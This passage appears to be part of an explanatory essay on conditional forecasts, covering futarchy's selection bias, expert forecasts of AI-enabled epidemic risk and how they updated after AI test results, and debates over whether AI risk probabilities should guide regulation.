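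| | Disasters with a pause | Disasters without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 92 of 130 (71%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| No shock | 1 of 20 (5%) | 732 of 9,780 (7.5%) |
| All futures | 93 of 150 (62%) | 788 of 9,850 (8%) |

Most futures with a pause also have a shock, but hardly any futures without a pause do. Comparing the two totals therefore mostly compares futures with a shock to futures without one. A different set of invented figures could give the same three answers and make a pause harmful, so the answers don't establish whether a pause helps or harms.

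In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight criticizes futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by comparing conditional market prices. Dynomight recommends reading these prices as one would read a correlation in medical data. The essay uses the standard notation P(U|do(C)) for the chance of U if someone brings C about rather than merely observes it.

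Random assignment would remove the problem. If a coin toss decided whether Congress imposed the pause, shocks would occur in 2% of futures whether or not there was a pause. The invented figures would then give a risk of 6.3% with a pause and 8.9% without. No legislature would decide that way, but in *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a less drastic version in which a government using conditional markets would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it was going to adopt. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased.

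Hanson argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias in markets arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before the decision. He and Dynomight discuss a market on two coins, in which only the coin with the higher price gets tossed and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders who expect to learn which kind B is before the market closes will pay more for it, because they get their money back if it turns out to always land tails. When someone ran this market, B's price rose well above A's. Hanson's remedies are to announce exactly when the decision will come and to let people with inside information trade. These would help less with a pause, since Congress may act at any time and in response to unforeseen events.

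Better questions can also help. FutureSearch tells its forecasting model to imagine advising the decision-maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It expects this to work when one identifiable person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grant-makers often meet these requirements but legislatures don't, and FutureSearch says it has not fixed the pause example. FutureSearch sells the product, and its evidence that the method works elsewhere is mainly that the model's reasoning looks sensible, which is a weak test.

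### An AI condition that came true

Epidemic forecasts offer a rare chance to see what happens after an AI condition comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test in the first quarter of 2026.

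Someone who held both forecasts could coherently give the condition at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5). That fits the study, since most respondents didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. If that person gave the condition a 5% chance, their estimate of the risk without it would be about 0.24%. The 0.3% baseline was therefore mostly a forecast for a world in which AI had not yet matched the virologists.

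OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. TIME's headline on the study was that today's AI could make pandemics five times as likely. That would be the right conclusion for a coherent expert who had learned only the test result, because the expert's old P(U|C) would become the new P(U), at least for 2028.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, recruited no earlier than August 2025. Their median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline and far below 1.5%. This survey's question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher, if anything.

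The two panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone was incoherent or failed to update. Some of the new respondents may not have known about o3's result. Others may have expected safeguards to offset it. In another scenario in the first study, where AI companies and suppliers of genetic material adopted precautions, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. Experts asked to suppose that AI had matched top virologists may also have imagined an AI that was just as useful in practice, but a high test score was enough to meet the condition.

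A randomised trial supports this last explanation. It gave some novices access to AI models for laboratory work and others only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the first group and 12% of the second to complete the main tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the paper on the trial, concludes that the models' high test scores had not translated into practical help for novices.

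Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the 77 forecasters again after they learned the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. Their median was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The overall forecast of 0.2% looks too low because it is below all three. But the figures may come from different rounds of the survey, and rounding could turn 0.25% into either 0.2% or 0.3%.

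The original respondents could settle part of the question by answering again and listing what they have learned since. Waiting for 2028 won't help much, because a year without such an epidemic has a probability of 98.5% under one forecast and 99.7% under the other. It would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate of the risk.

### Should policymakers use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI, partly because such forecasts are hard to score. They accept that the estimates may be useful to researchers and companies, but argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom and that a forecaster can't supply that justification. No past events are similar enough to give a rate, as car accidents do for insurers, and no theory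 lets forecasters estimate the risk, as physics does for astronomers studying asteroids. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and in the 2022 extinction tournament, participants' estimates varied by a factor of at least 100.

Some argue that a good track record can't make up for incoherent forecasts, because good forecasters may still greatly exaggerate rare risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of a lower Brier penalty.

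That number overstates the problem. If both forecasters predict the same events, most of the effect of luck cancels out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. About a thousand would be enough if every true probability were below 1%. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble human extinction, so the objection about similar events still applies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that governments should act as if the risk were zero. An official who decides against restrictions also relies on a judgment about the risk, and leaving it unstated makes it harder to challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. Even if they are right, that isn't a reason to trust any particular low estimate.

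Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers keep the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. If three faces of a die are visible, one marked with a star and two blank, someone might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But only one of the six faces is known to have a star, and four could have one. Lohn calls these figures belief (1/6) and plausibility (4/6). An expert who puts catastrophe at 25% may have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. The distinction is useful to a policymaker, though a range from 0.1% to 99.7% gives little help in deciding how much to spend.

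Abaluck goes further and proposes that conditional forecasts trigger regulation. Several AI models with access to a company's code and research notes would estimate the risk of specific disasters over the next 12 months. If the estimated risk were high enough, development would pause until it fell. The models would first have to perform well against human forecasters on more frequent events, such as model releases and security incidents. These tests would identify models that forecast ordinary events badly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to models that pass, because skill at forecasting release dates may not extend to disasters.

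Abaluck concedes that a decision-maker would ideally know how each possible regulation would change the risk. The proposal uses forecasts only to signal that some action is needed, and people then choose the action. Even for that purpose, the forecast level of risk has to be roughly right. In the licensing example, a regulator who intervenes when the risk reaches 4% would act on the forecaster's stated risk of 5%, but not on the 2.6% implied by the same forecaster's other answers.
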